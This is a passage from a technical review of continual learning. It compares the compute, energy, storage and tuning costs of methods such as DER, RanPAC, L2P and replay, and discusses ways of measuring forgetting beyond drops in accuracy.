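DER (dynamically expandable representation) adds a new network for each group of classes and combines all their features. It was the most accurate continual learner, but it needed almost twice as many updates as joint training and ten times as many parameters. WA, which corrects a bias towards new classes in the network's last layer, also needed more updates than joint training. REMIND freezes the early layers after the first group and replays compressed features instead of images. It needed about half as many updates as joint training.

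DER is 3.4 points more accurate than REMIND, but a researcher who also considered computation could easily prefer REMIND. The true difference in computation is probably larger than it appears in the table, because each REMIND update trains only the later layers, whereas DER has to run each image through a growing number of networks.

Most of these figures come from the methods' own papers. Harun and colleagues ran only REMIND themselves, using the same class order as most of the others, so differences in tuning may explain some of the gaps in accuracy. Harun and colleagues also left out the compute used to learn the first 100 classes, which makes every continual method look slightly more efficient relative to joint training.

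The choice of baseline matters more. The table shows joint training as a single run at the end. If a company wanted a new model after each of the nine later groups and retrained from scratch each time with the same number of passes, it would need about 623 million updates, far more than DER's 213 million. So DER compares poorly with joint training for someone who needs only the final model, but not for someone who needs all the intermediate ones.

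The storage figures include the images a method is currently training on, which the methods' own papers had left out. Apart from REMIND, the continual methods could keep 20,000 old images for replay, which take up 3 GB. They also had to store the current group of 100 classes, well over 100,000 images, while they trained on it. This brought the total to about 22 GB, more than seven times the stated replay memory, so a device with room for only 3 GB could not run them as described. Smaller groups would need less space, but many methods forget much more when they learn from small groups.

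### Measuring energy directly

In *How green is continual learning, really?*, Trinci, Magistri and colleagues (2024) measured energy use on a desktop-class machine with one NVIDIA RTX 3060 graphics processor. They used CodeCarbon to estimate the energy consumed by the graphics processor, central processor and memory. The graphics processor accounted for about 79 per cent of the total during training. Every method started from the same vision Transformer, which had about 80 million parameters and was pretrained on ImageNet. The results exclude the energy used for that pretraining.

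On CIFAR-100, split into ten tasks, the results were:

| Method | Final accuracy (%) | Training energy (kWh) |
|---|---|---|
| Joint training after every task | 92.45 | 5.80 |
| RanPAC | 90.69 | 0.12 |
| EASE | 87.11 | 0.79 |
| L2P | 84.78 | 1.26 |
| iCaRL | 80.55 | 1.61 |
| Naive fine-tuning | 69.09 | 1.07 |

RanPAC came within 1.8 points of joint training while using about a fiftieth of the energy. It trains a small set of added weights on the first task and then freezes the network. For each later task, it only updates statistics, such as the average features of each class, which takes far less computation than training.

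CodeCarbon's errors could not explain a gap this large. They could matter for smaller differences, such as the one between L2P and naive fine-tuning, although running every method on the same machine makes the errors more likely to be similar across methods.

Joint training here means retraining after every task, which is why it used about 5.4 times as much energy as naive fine-tuning, close to the ratio of 55 to 10 calculated above. A single joint run at the end would have used roughly 1.05 kWh. L2P and iCaRL would save no energy compared with that single run, while RanPAC would still use only about a ninth as much.

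### How energy grows with the number of tasks

If each task has n images, a method that trains only on the current task processes nT images over T tasks, multiplied by the number of passes, so its energy use grows linearly with the number of tasks. Retraining on all the data so far at each new task processes nT(T+1)/2 images, again multiplied by the number of passes. Its energy use grows quadratically, so doubling the number of tasks in a long sequence takes about four times as much energy.

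Replay can also grow quadratically. If a method stores m images from each finished task and trains on all of them every time, it processes

$$nT + m\,\frac{T(T-1)}{2}$$

Because m is usually much smaller than n, the growth is hard to notice at first. iCaRL stored 20 images per class in these experiments, so its memory grew with every task. A method with a fixed total memory size would avoid the quadratic term.

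Trinci and colleagues checked this by splitting ImageNet-R, a set of 30,000 paintings, toys and other depictions of objects from 200 ImageNet classes, into 20 tasks instead of 10. Energy use rose from 2.88 to 5.53 kWh for joint training and from 1.15 to 1.76 kWh for iCaRL, but hardly changed for L2P, at 0.62 and 0.64 kWh. A benchmark with only a few large tasks will therefore underestimate how much energy continual learning saves over joint training for someone who updates a model often.

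### Few trainable parameters can still use a lot of energy

L2P used more energy than naive fine-tuning on CIFAR-100, even though it trains fewer than 100,000 parameters and naive fine-tuning trains about 80 million. L2P leaves the pretrained network frozen and learns short "prompts", extra inputs that steer the network towards the right answer. It runs each image through the whole network twice, first to choose the prompts and then, with the prompts added, to make a prediction.

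Freezing the network in L2P saves less compute than one might expect, because training still has to pass gradients back through the frozen layers to reach the prompts. RanPAC saves much more because it passes no gradients back after the first task. If a paper reported only the number of trainable parameters, L2P and RanPAC would appear to need similarly little compute.

### Training cost against inference cost

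A method that takes little compute to train can take a lot to use. L2P uses roughly twice the energy of an ordinary model for each prediction because it needs two passes through the network. EASE adds a small module for every task and runs each image through the network once per module, so each prediction takes more compute as it learns more tasks. RanPAC needs one pass and a slightly larger final calculation. Replay increases the compute needed for training but not for prediction.

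The saving from cheaper training eventually runs out if each prediction costs more. The number of predictions at which this happens is the break-even point:

$$N = \frac{E_{\text{joint}} - E_{\text{method}}}{e_{\text{method}} - e_{\text{joint}}}$$

Each E is the total energy for training, and each e is the energy for one prediction. On CIFAR-100, L2P used 4.54 kWh (about 16 million joules) less training energy than repeated joint training. If its second pass added one joule to each prediction, that saving would be gone after about 16 million predictions.

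On ImageNet-R, Trinci and colleagues found that RanPAC reached its break-even point after more than 10 million requests, and EASE after far fewer. Ten million requests is a lot for a factory's inspection system, but a popular website handling 100 requests a second reaches that number in about 28 hours. The break-even point rises with the amount of training data, since retraining on a larger collection uses more energy. The same method may save energy for a company that retrains daily on a huge collection but waste it for one that retrains once a year.

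Dehghani and colleagues cite 2019 estimates from NVIDIA and Amazon that inference accounted for 80 to 90 per cent of machine-learning work. For a heavily used model, a small increase in the cost of each prediction can therefore outweigh a large saving in training.

### Cheap methods and unfamiliar images

RanPAC's low cost depends on features that the network has mostly learned beforehand, so Trinci and colleagues also tested it on a harder sequence, DN4IL. This has six tasks, each with 100 classes in a different visual style, such as quick sketches or infographics. RanPAC scored 67.9 per cent and joint training 76.0, a gap of 8.2 points compared with 1.8 on CIFAR-100. The large change in style between tasks is a likely reason, since RanPAC stops adapting its features after the first task. It may not be the only reason, because RanPAC was also 7.2 points behind on ImageNet-R with ten tasks.

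RanPAC remained far cheaper, at 0.20 kWh against 4.78. iCaRL, which keeps training the whole network, came within 1.6 points of RanPAC but used 2.64 kWh. Whether 8 points of accuracy are worth 4.6 kWh depends on the application. That much electricity costs very little, so for a small medical classifier retraining would be an easy choice. (Both Trinci and colleagues and Harun and colleagues also combine accuracy and resources into a single score.)

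### Retraining when the old data are available

Since the studies by Harun and Trinci, some researchers have dropped the limit on stored data and asked how much computation reusing an old model can save. Verwimp and colleagues took an image network that had learned 70 of the CIFAR-100 classes and taught it the remaining 30, with all the old images still available. They did not count the computation used to train the old model.

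Simply continuing to train on all the images was no faster than retraining from scratch and ended with slightly lower accuracy. This fits the loss of plasticity that Dohare and colleagues found in their own CIFAR-100 experiment. Verwimp and colleagues then made four changes. They shrank the old weights and added a little random noise, discouraged the weights from moving far from their initial values, used the easiest and hardest old images less often, and lowered the learning rate faster. With these changes, the network reached the same accuracy as retraining from scratch but used up to 2.7 times less computation.

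A comparison like this can be unfair if researchers tune only the new method for speed, as Dehghani and colleagues warn. Verwimp and colleagues tried the same changes on networks trained from scratch. Some helped there too, but less, so at least part of the saving came from reusing the old model.

### The cost of updating language models

For language models, the savings can be worth much more. In *TiC-LM*, Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025) trained three-billion-parameter models on 114 snapshots of the web from 2013 to 2024. For comparison, they trained seven models from scratch, one for roughly every two years of data, on 1.16 trillion tokens in total. Their best continual learner used 440 billion tokens, about 2.6 times fewer, and spent half of each month's training on older text.

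On held-out web text, this learner nearly matched or outperformed the retrained models. The saving did come with worse results on some other tests, including documentation for NumPy, a long-established programming library. On a set of 22 general tasks, the learner scored 49.3 per cent, against 50.6 for the latest retrained model.

The factor of 2.6 also depends on the two-year schedule. The continual learner produced an updated model every month, and retraining from scratch that often would have taken far more compute. Li and colleagues compared methods by tokens and did not count the storage needed for old text or the extra running time of EWC. Omitting the running time makes EWC look more efficient than it was, but their best learner did not use EWC.

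Some newer systems learn by improving a language model's prompts, so much of their cost comes from generating text. *From a Prompt to Repertoires* (2026) compares such methods over a sequence of three stages. Its own method used 6.8 GPU-hours, while a rival method, GEPA, used 6.0. But GEPA also needed a paid hosted model to refine its prompts, which brought its total cost to $23.52, compared with $13.60 for the paper's method. Ranking the two by GPU-hours would give the opposite order to ranking them by price.

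These totals leave out the charge for text sent to hosted models. In this comparison, the omission only understates GEPA's cost. In a second comparison, every method ran on a hosted model, so the missing charge could change how the methods rank by cost.

### Learning on a phone

Harun and colleagues were especially concerned about devices with little memory and computing power. In *Fine-Tuning a 3B-Parameter LLM on a Smartphone*, Geyko, Mosbach and Brinkmann (2026) have now measured complete training runs on an iPhone 17 Pro. They compressed and froze the weights of a three-billion-parameter language model, then trained a small set of added weights, called an adapter, on one user's past product reviews.

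With 405 reviews, training took 1.74 hours on battery power and used 26.2 kilojoules, or 47 per cent of a full charge. With 987 reviews, the battery ran out just over halfway through. Time and energy both grew in proportion to the number of tokens, at about 0.01 seconds and 0.04 joules per token, so an app could predict both before training began.

The phone slowed to about half its initial speed as it heated up, and most of the slowdown came within minutes. Timing only the first few steps would underestimate the full run's duration by a factor of about two. Pausing to let the phone cool did not help, because the pauses took more time than the faster steps saved.

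Memory was a separate limit, because the phone's operating system stopped any training run that used more than about 6 GB. When the software stored all its intermediate results, it could not train on examples of 512 tokens, and most of the reviews were longer than that. Recomputing those results instead of storing them allowed examples of 1,024 tokens with a peak memory use of 4.1 GB, but slowed training by 15 to 23 per cent.

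As with L2P, training few parameters did not make the computation small. The adapter accounted for only 4 to 7 per cent of each training step, and the frozen model took up nearly all the rest. Geyko and colleagues also found a faster routine for the backward calculation that Apple's software contained but never used. They repaired errors in the routine, which cut the training time from 2.55 hours to 1.74 and the energy by a third. The training still required the same arithmetic, so a count of operations would have missed this improvement.

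In a separate test on tagging films, adapters trained on the phone raised accuracy over all questions from 36.6 to 48.6 per cent. The average gain per user was only 2.7 points. The overall gain was larger because people with long histories gained the most and supplied many of the questions. Their adapters also took the most energy to train. Geyko and colleagues trained each adapter once, so they did not measure how much energy regular updates would use. If the phone retrained on a user's whole history every time, the total energy would grow quadratically, as it does for joint training on a server.

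## Do the same methods win when computation is held equal?

Many of the rankings described so far compare methods that used different amounts of computation. A method may score higher only because it trained for longer, and a simple baseline might have done as well with the same amount of training.

In *GDumb*, Prabhu, Torr and Dokania (2020) tested a baseline that makes no attempt to learn continually. GDumb, short for "greedy sampler and dumb learner", stores images as they arrive. Once its memory is full, it makes room for new classes by deleting random images from whichever class has the most. When someone needs a prediction, it trains a new network from scratch on only the stored images.

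On CIFAR-10 with a memory of 1,000 images, GDumb scored 61.3 per cent. MIR, the replay method that picks the examples most at risk of being forgotten, scored 47.6, iCaRL 32.4 and GEM 17.5. GDumb trained on about 2 per cent of the training images, while the other methods also trained on the rest. On a benchmark like this, a score below GDumb's is not evidence that a method has built up knowledge over the sequence.

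Prabhu, Torr and Dokania blamed the benchmarks, which usually present classes in fixed groups with sharp boundaries. Small changes to this arrangement could reverse a ranking. When CIFAR-100 arrived in 20 equal groups, GDumb's accuracy averaged 45.2 per cent, far behind iCaRL (58.8) and BiC (63.8), which corrects a bias towards new classes. When the sequence began with 50 classes and added the rest one at a time, GDumb averaged 58.4 per cent, ahead of iCaRL (44.2) and BiC (47.1).

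They also objected to how researchers label methods as "online". GEM counts as online because it uses each new example only once, but it solves an optimisation problem during training. In one comparison, GEM trained for 5,238 seconds, while GDumb took 60 seconds on a slower processor.

The GDumb comparisons were not equal in computation either. GDumb could train on its stored images until its results stopped improving, while the online methods it was compared with saw most images once. GDumb also used a form of data augmentation that mixes pieces of different images, which may explain part of its lead. The 60 seconds covers training only one model. *Practical Recommendations for Replay-based Continual Learning Methods* (2022) calls GDumb efficient but not a valid continual learning strategy, because it has to retrain from scratch for every new task.

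### A fixed budget at every step

*Computationally Budgeted Continual Learning* (Prabhu, Hammoud and colleagues, 2023) gave every method the same amount of computation at each step and let each one store all past data. The experiments took more than 1,500 GPU-hours.

The experiments used two image collections. ImageNet2K combines the 1.2 million images of the standard 1,000 ImageNet classes with 1.2 million images of 1,000 new classes. The standard images were in memory from the start, and the new ones arrived in 20 steps of 60,000, either shuffled or a few classes at a time. The other collection, Continual Google Landmarks V2 (CGLM), is the stream of dated landmark photographs, used here with 580,000 training images in 20 steps. All methods started from the same network, pretrained on ImageNet.

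The budget for each step was 400 training iterations on ImageNet2K and 100 on CGLM, with 1,500 images per iteration. On ImageNet2K, that is 600,000 images per step. By the fifth step the memory held 1.5 million images, so a method could train on at most 40 per cent of them before the next step.

Some methods do extra work in each iteration, and Prabhu and colleagues charged for it by allowing fewer iterations. If the extra work costs a fraction e of an ordinary iteration, an equal budget of C allows

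$$\text{iterations} = \frac{C}{1+e}$$

A forward pass, which runs images through the network without updating it, takes about a third of the computation of an ordinary iteration. The compute-intensive sampling methods ran three candidate images through the network for each one they kept. This added the equivalent of one ordinary iteration to each step (e = 1), so these methods were limited to 200 iterations instead of 400.

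Distillation trains the new network to imitate the old one's outputs, which requires one extra forward pass. With e = 1/3, the formula gives 300 iterations, but Prabhu and colleagues allowed only 267. They counted a forward pass as half an iteration for distillation, but as a third for sampling. They therefore slightly overestimated the computation distillation requires.

The table compares the better distillation methods with ordinary replay that draws equally from all classes. The figures are accuracies in per cent, averaged over the 20 steps.

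| Stream | Replay | Replay with distillation |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet2K, shuffled | 55.9 | 54.9 |
| ImageNet2K, by class | 64.9 | 64.0 |
| CGLM | 35.7 | 26.4 |

Overcounting distillation's computation might explain the one-point differences on ImageNet2K. It is unlikely to explain the nine-point gap on CGLM, because 12 per cent more iterations would probably not close it. Distillation did trail by less on CGLM as the budget grew, with final accuracy 11.4 points behind at 40 iterations per step and 3.9 points behind at 400.

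Sampling methods that need a lot of computation did not help either. The best of them, which grouped similar images and picked a varied set, did clearly worse than choosing at random. Several other methods adjust the network's last layer with almost no extra computation. Some of these led in the early steps, but none was consistently better than replay. WA, which had done well in Harun and colleagues' comparison, failed here.

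Prabhu and colleagues conclude that no existing method beats uniform random sampling from memory, although drawing equally from all classes did beat it by 2.5 points on shuffled ImageNet2K, and they used this class-balanced sampling as the baseline for later tests. It needs no more computation than uniform sampling, so the evidence still counts against additions that need much more. Prabhu and colleagues also divided CGLM into 50 and 200 steps while keeping the total computation the same, and replay still beat distillation.

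Training only the network's last layer was a partial exception. It took so much less computation per iteration that the budget allowed three times as many iterations. On CGLM, it scored 23.7 points lower than full training when both started from the usual pretrained network. The gap was 9.5 points when both started from a stronger network, which had also trained on a billion Instagram images. Training the last layer of the stronger network also scored 8.1 points higher on average than full training of the weaker one. The budget excludes the computation used for pretraining, so this approach is useful mainly to someone who can download the stronger network.

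All these images had labels. In *Continual Learning on a Diet*, Zhang, Mohamed and colleagues (2024) kept the fixed budget but labelled only a small share of the images, as little as 1 per cent in one test. Replay began to overfit the few labelled images after about 400 iterations, and further training made its results worse. Their method, DietCL, uses part of its budget to learn to fill in hidden patches of unlabelled images. It beat existing methods by 2 to 4 points. A specialised method can therefore win at equal computation when labels are scarce and the baseline can't make good use of its remaining budget.

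### When the stream does not wait

A test with a fixed budget still assumes that the data pause while the model trains. On a social network, posts keep arriving during training, and a hate speech filter has to classify them with whatever version of the model is ready. *Real-Time Evaluation in Online Continual Learning* (Ghunaim, Bibi and colleagues, 2023) tests methods on a stream of data that doesn't wait for training to finish. A method that trains too slowly skips some of the data and makes its predictions with an outdated model in the meantime.

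Suppose a new batch arrives every minute and a method needs 2.5 minutes to train on one. In ten minutes, it trains on four of the ten batches, or 40 per cent. A method that needs one minute per batch trains on all ten.

Ghunaim and colleagues used CLOC, the stream of photographs in which the model has to guess where each one was taken. They set the speed of the stream so that plain replay could just keep up, and estimated every other method's delay from its operation count.

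| Method | Computation relative to replay | Batches used (%) | Online accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain replay | 1 | 100 | 20.3 |
| ACE | 1 | 100 | 19.4 |
| LwF | 1.33 | 75 | 18.7 |
| RWalk | 2 | 50 | 16.1 |
| MIR | 2.5 | 40 | 11.9 |
| PoLRS | 3 | 33 | 13.6 |
| GSS | 6 | 17 | 9.1 |

ACE changes how the network learns from new examples, LwF uses distillation, and RWalk penalises changes to important weights. PoLRS trains three copies of the network to choose a learning rate, and GSS selects a varied set of examples to store. Apart from MIR and PoLRS, the methods that use less computation rank higher.

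Skipped data do not fully explain these results. Ghunaim and colleagues made plain replay skip as many batches as each rival and spend the time on extra updates, and it still won every comparison. They then slowed the stream so that each compute-intensive method could use every batch. RWalk now beat plain replay, which was idle half the time. When replay used that time for more updates, it beat RWalk by a wide margin, MIR by 11 points and GSS by 17.

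These results are measured in online accuracy, and the blind classifier of Hammoud and colleagues, which reached 17 per cent on CLOC, would beat four of the seven methods in the table. A delayed method will miss short runs of identical labels, so some of its loss may be unrelated to recognising places. The results are strong evidence of how well the methods keep up with this stream, but near-future accuracy would be a better measure of what the models learned.

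### Tuning as part of the cost

All these budgets leave out the search for good settings, such as the learning rate or the strength of a penalty. Cha and Cho (2024), in *Hyperparameters in Continual Learning*, tried 30 random combinations of settings for each method and trained each combination on five different class orders, which makes 150 training runs per method before the final test. At the 0.12 kWh that RanPAC used on CIFAR-100, 150 runs would take 18 kWh, about three times as much as one full sequence of joint training after every task. The final run can therefore be a small part of the total energy used. Joint training needs tuning too, so this comparison doesn't show that RanPAC uses more energy overall.

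The usual way of tuning is also impossible in real use. Researchers run through the whole sequence many times, keep the best settings, and report results on the same sequence. Anyone who can do this already has all the data and could use joint training. *Online Continual Learning in Image Classification* found the practice common in 2021.

Cha and Cho tuned each method on one dataset and tested it on another with the same number of tasks and classes. On the tuning data, newer methods generally did better than older ones, as their papers had reported. On the new data, three of the newest, FOSTER, BEEF and MEMO, fell well below older methods such as WA and BiC. BEEF's training broke down completely on some class orders. DER stayed near the top in most tests, though it adds a network for each group of classes.

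Results with pretrained models were similar. RanPAC did best in most tests and often beat the newer EASE, but its accuracy dropped sharply in several cases where the tuning and test data were very different. Reusing the same settings for many later updates spreads out the computation spent finding them, but this works only if the settings suit future data.

Tuning on a short, separate sequence of tasks takes less computation. In the A-GEM paper, Chaudhry and colleagues used three tasks for tuning and kept the other 17 for a test in which the learner saw each example once. With 30 combinations of settings, tuning on three tasks takes 90 rounds of training on a task, compared with 510 for tuning on all 17 test tasks. This approach assumes that the tuning tasks resemble the later ones, and three tasks may be too few to show whether a setting still works after 17.

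### Whether storage or computation is the tighter limit

Replay wins these tests partly because it can store all past examples. Prabhu and colleagues defend keeping them all by comparing cloud prices. Storing the 33 GB of ImageNet costs about 66 cents a month, while a million training iterations on it cost around $500. Chaudhry and colleagues had argued in the A-GEM paper that a learner should not be allowed to keep all its past examples, because the problem would then become ordinary training on many tasks at once. A fixed computation budget partly addresses this objection, since a learner with too little time to revisit its data still has to choose what to train on.

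Privacy is a harder objection, because a company that must delete customers' data after a few months cannot sample from everything it has ever received. Prabhu and colleagues reply that the small memories in standard benchmarks would break such a rule too, since the algorithm selects which examples to keep, and that a network can itself reveal the images it trained on. Both points are fair criticisms of using privacy to justify a small replay memory, but a company that has to delete its data still needs a method that works without the deleted data.

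Storage can also be limited on small devices, which may change the rankings. GDumb's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 61.3 per cent with 1,000 stored images to 35.0 per cent with 200, and with none it was no better than chance. Some methods are designed for limited storage. *FETCH* (2024) stores compressed features instead of images. The method in *Random Representations Outperform Online Continually Learned Representations* (2024) stores no examples and classifies images using random features that are never trained. The budgeted experiments assume that storage is plentiful, so they provide little evidence about such methods.

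### Tests on large models

Most of the evidence so far comes from networks that are small by current standards. Roth, Udandarao and colleagues (2024), in *A Practitioner's Guide to Continual Multimodal Pretraining*, ran a budgeted test on CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Their benchmark, FoMo-in-Flux, updates the model 20 times. It measures learning on 41 datasets and retention on 22 others that the updates never use. Storage is unlimited, and each update has a budget in memory-adjusted FLOPs:

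$$\text{MAF} = \text{FLOPs} \times \frac{\text{peak memory of the method}}{\text{peak memory of full fine-tuning}}$$

A method that does the same arithmetic as full fine-tuning but needs twice the memory therefore gets half as many iterations.

EWC kept most of the model's original ability but learned very little. This may be partly because the budget counted memory as well as operations. EWC stores extra values for every weight, so a budget based on operations alone would have allowed it more training. Synaptic intelligence, which also penalises changes to important weights, was no better than fine-tuning. Roth and colleagues did not test distillation, citing earlier evidence that it does not help when storage is unlimited.

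Models learned the most with fine-tuning, but they also lost the most. Fine-tuning in this study already included replay, with a third of the training examples coming from earlier updates and another third from general pretraining data. Without the examples from earlier updates, accuracy on the 41 datasets was 14 points lower.

The best trade-off came from model merging, which averages the weights from before and after each update:

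$$\theta_t = w\,\theta_{t-1} + (1-w)\,\theta'_t$$

Here θₜ₋₁ is the model before the update, θ′ₜ is the same model after training on the new data, and w was between 0.85 and 0.95. The merged model learned somewhat less than the fine-tuned one but retained much more, and merging adds almost no computation. Merging also benefited more from extra computation, which a comparison at a single budget would not have shown. With up to six times as much computation, a combined score for learning and retention kept rising with merging, whereas fine-tuning alone reached its best score early.

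The language-model results in TiC-LM also favour replay. EWC and distillation did not prevent enough forgetting, even though the comparison counted only tokens and ignored the extra time these two methods take to run. Li and colleagues tuned each method on only the first 10 of the 114 monthly steps.

However, reserving half of each month's training for new text worked better than sampling equally from every month seen so far. With equal sampling, the newest month gets only 1 per cent of training by the hundredth month, and the model learns too little from it. The right amount of replay also depended on the subject. Replay helped with mathematics questions and the NumPy documentation, but could hurt on Stack Overflow questions and the documentation for PyTorch, a machine-learning library, where older text goes out of date quickly.

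Careful selection can also save more computation than it uses. It did so for Zhao and colleagues' medical language model, because the selected documents made up a much smaller training set. In the 2023 image tests, however, choosing examples took as much computation as training on them and still gave worse results than random sampling.

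## Does a fall in accuracy mean that knowledge was lost?

A fall in accuracy does not by itself show that knowledge was lost, because it can have several causes. Suppose a network scores 80 per cent on its first task, and 30 per cent on the same images several tasks later. Its forgetting on that task is 50 points, but it may have lost much less knowledge than this figure suggests. The test may have become harder, because the network now has more classes to choose from. The network's probabilities may have shifted only slightly, but enough to put a wrong answer ahead of the right one. The knowledge may still be in the weights but have no effect on the answers until a little retraining brings it back. Or the network may have lost the features it used to recognise those images.

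### When the test gets harder

Even a classifier that guesses at random can appear to forget, as Michel, Chierchia and colleagues (2023) show in *New metrics for analyzing continual learners*. In their example, ten classes arrive two at a time. Random guesses are right 50 per cent of the time with two classes, 25 per cent with four and 10 per cent with all ten. Accuracy on the first task therefore falls by 40 points, and average forgetting over the four earlier tasks is 16 points, although the classifier never learned anything. Michel and colleagues call this setup-induced forgetting.

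When a network learns CIFAR-100 in ten groups, chance accuracy falls from 10 per cent to 1 per cent as the number of classes grows from 10 to 100. Guessing alone would therefore produce an average forgetting of only about 2 points. A trained network has more accuracy to lose as classes are added. Van de Ven and colleagues found that joint training scored 78.8 per cent when the network knew which group an image came from, and 49.8 per cent when it had to choose among all 100 classes. Joint training uses all the data at once, so the 29-point difference reflects a harder problem and not forgetting.

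Michel and colleagues correct for this by multiplying average accuracy at each stage by the share of classes that have arrived:

$$\mathrm{RAA}_k = \frac{C_k}{C_K}\,\mathrm{AA}_k$$

Average accuracy after each task can be rescaled to account for chance, using the number of classes seen so far and the number at the end. If accuracy falls in proportion to chance, the rescaled curve is flat. In a test on Tiny ImageNet, with 200 classes split into 100 tasks, ordinary average accuracy fell for every method. The rescaled curves showed that GDumb stopped improving relative to chance after about 25 tasks, and replay after about 65.

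This correction is probably too large. Going from 10 classes to 100 cuts chance accuracy to a tenth, but joint training kept almost two thirds of its accuracy. A method could therefore lose a lot of knowledge while its rescaled curve kept rising. The correction also doesn't change the final score, because the multiplier reaches 1 at the last task. Researchers can remove the added difficulty from a final score by restricting the classes the network can choose from, as cumulative accuracy does.

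The unrestricted test still matters to users, because a network that never learned to tell cats from cows will mistake one for the other. But since the network never had that knowledge, these mistakes don't show that it lost any.

### When confidence changes

Accuracy depends only on the network's top answer. Anwar, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *The Gentle Collapse*, compare two sets of output probabilities for the same image:

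| | True class | Class 2 | Class 3 | Class 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output A | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Output B | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.15 |

Outputs A and B both give the wrong answer, so if further training changed a network's output from A to B, its accuracy on this image would stay at zero. But its loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it gives the true class, would rise from 0.73 to 3.00.

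The reverse can also happen. Suppose the network had earlier given the true class 0.50 and class 2 only 0.47. Moving from there to A makes a right answer wrong but raises the loss only from 0.69 to 0.73. Measuring forgetting as the rise in loss on old test images would show how small this change was.

Anwar and colleagues propose six other measures, all between 0 and 1, where higher is better. The table gives four of them. Here p is the probability of the true class, r is that class's rank by probability, and C is the number of classes.

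| Measure | Formula | Output A | Output B |
|---|---|---|---|
| True-label rank | $1-\frac{r-1}{C-1}$ | 0.67 | 0 |
| True-label confidence | $p$ | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Confusion margin | $1+p-p_{\max}$ | 0.99 | 0.35 |
| Normalised KL divergence | $1-\frac{\min(-\ln p,\ \ln C)}{\ln C}$ | 0.47 | 0 |

The other two are versions of the rank measure that give more weight to the top positions.

The rank and margin measures equal 1 for every correct answer, however unsure the model is, so they don't show a fall in confidence until the answer changes. Confidence and divergence do show it, but they reach the bottom of their range once the true class has almost no probability. In a replay experiment on CIFAR-100, Anwar and colleagues had 31 observations where accuracy on a class was zero. The middle half of the confidence scores ranged only from 0.00 to 0.01, while the middle half of the confusion margins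 ranged from 0.32 to 0.50. The median true-label rank was 0.65, compared with about 0.5 for a random ranking, so in many of these cases the model retained only slight information about the class.

They then used the measures to decide which images to replay, choosing more from classes whose scores were getting worse. With the logarithmic version of the rank measure, final accuracy rose from 36.3 to 41.7 per cent and forgetting fell from 53.2 to 44.5 points. Using the loss worked about as well, with 41.4 per cent accuracy and 43.7 points of forgetting. Using accuracy helped much less, and over a window of only three passes through the data it did worse than choosing at random. The improvement seems to depend on using a continuous measure, such as the loss, which researchers already have.

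### Relative losses and individual answers

A drop in percentage points is hard to interpret when networks start from different levels. A network that falls from 90 to 70 per cent and one that falls from 40 to 20 have both lost 20 points, but the first has lost 22 per cent of its accuracy and the second has lost half. Graldi, Breccia and colleagues (2025), in *The Importance of Being Lazy*, therefore average the relative drops:

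$$\mathrm{CFr} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{j=1}^{T-1}\frac{R_{j,j}-R_{T,j}}{R_{j,j}}$$

Learner A from the earlier example lost 24 of its 90 points on task 1 and 14 of its 92 on task 2, which gives a rate of 20.9 per cent.

Graldi and colleagues needed this measure because they compared networks that had learned their tasks to different levels of accuracy. Earlier studies had disagreed about whether wider networks forget less. On a split version of CIFAR-10, Graldi and colleagues found that extra width reduced the forgetting rate when the network's features stayed close to their starting values during training, but not when the features changed a lot.

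The relative rate does not account for chance accuracy. In a task with two possible answers, a fall from 90 to 50 per cent leaves the network at chance, but the formula gives a relative fall of only 44 per cent. Graldi and colleagues also calculate the rate from training loss, because their theory predicts how that loss changes. Ratios of losses can mislead when the starting value is close to zero. A rise in loss from 0.01 to 0.10 is a tenfold increase, although the probability of the right answer has fallen only from 99 to 90 per cent.

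Averages can also hide losses, because gains can cancel them out. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, point out that knowing one US president does not make up for forgetting another. They ask a language model the same questions before and after a stage of training, and count the answers that went from right to wrong separately from those that went from wrong to right. If a model gets 600 of 1,000 four-option questions right before the training and 600 right after it, its accuracy has not changed, but it may have lost 150 right answers and gained 150 others.

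Some of these changes are luck. Harmon and colleagues assume that a model either knows an answer or guesses evenly among the k options, and estimate the share of answers lost by chance as

$$F_{\text{chance}} = \frac{1-a_{\text{pre}}}{k-1}\,(1-a_{\text{post}})$$

The a terms are the accuracies before and after training. The first factor is the share of questions the model guessed correctly before training, and the second is the share it got wrong afterwards. In the example, this gives (0.4/3) × 0.4, or 53 questions in 1,000. Subtracting these from the 150 lost answers leaves 97.

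That allowance for guessing may be too small. If the model guesses again on the questions it first guessed correctly, it will be wrong three times in four, which would account for 100 lost answers instead of 53. Researchers could check this by testing the unchanged model twice and counting how many answers differ.

Harmon and colleagues compared almost 30 models with their earlier versions on 12 benchmarks. Forgetting was mostly low to moderate, and lower than earlier work on continual learning had led them to expect. Instruction tuning caused more forgetting on questions about culture and general knowledge. Training base models to reason brought large gains in mathematics and logic.

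They also found that a wrong answer did not necessarily mean that a model had lost the knowledge. When asked who was president, a model specialised for coding might reply and then add code, often containing other answers, which made the intended answer hard to extract. Putting a few worked examples in the prompt reduced the problem.

### When a little retraining restores the answers

Inamdar, Milenia and colleagues (2026), in *Re-evaluating Continual Learning with Few-Shot Adaptation*, measured how much performance comes back with a few examples. They saved the network after each task and tested each saved copy on every task in the sequence, past and future. They ran each test with no examples, as is usual, and again after ten training steps on 1, 2, 5 or 10 examples of the task being tested. For a sequence of 20 tasks, this meant 2,000 tests.

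On task sequences made from MNIST and CIFAR-100, networks trained with naive fine-tuning often scored close to chance on old tasks when given no examples of them, far below networks trained with replay. With five examples, they recovered much of their earlier accuracy and came close to replay. Five examples raised accuracy much less on tasks the networks had not yet learned, so the networks were recovering something from their earlier training, as Hetherington and Seidenberg's addition network did when it relearned the ones addition facts.

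The tests also showed differences in plasticity that did not appear in ordinary scores. Accuracy on each task just after training was about the same for every method. But after ten examples of a future task, EWC was well behind on the longer sequences, and on two 20-task sequences it got worse as it learned more tasks. Naive fine-tuning remained competitive with the other methods.

Inamdar and colleagues also wanted to measure how quickly a network improves, regardless of where it starts and finishes. Their measure, per-shot plasticity, uses the curve of error against number of examples. It rescales the curve so that the highest error becomes 1 and the lowest becomes 0, then takes the average height:

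$$\mathrm{SAUCE} = \frac{\bar{l}-l_{\min}}{l_{\max}-l_{\min}}$$

Here l̄ is the average error over the range of examples, and lower scores are better. Three invented learners show how it behaves:

| Error (%) after | 0 examples | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast learner | 80 | 40 | 30 | 22 | 20 | 0.13 |
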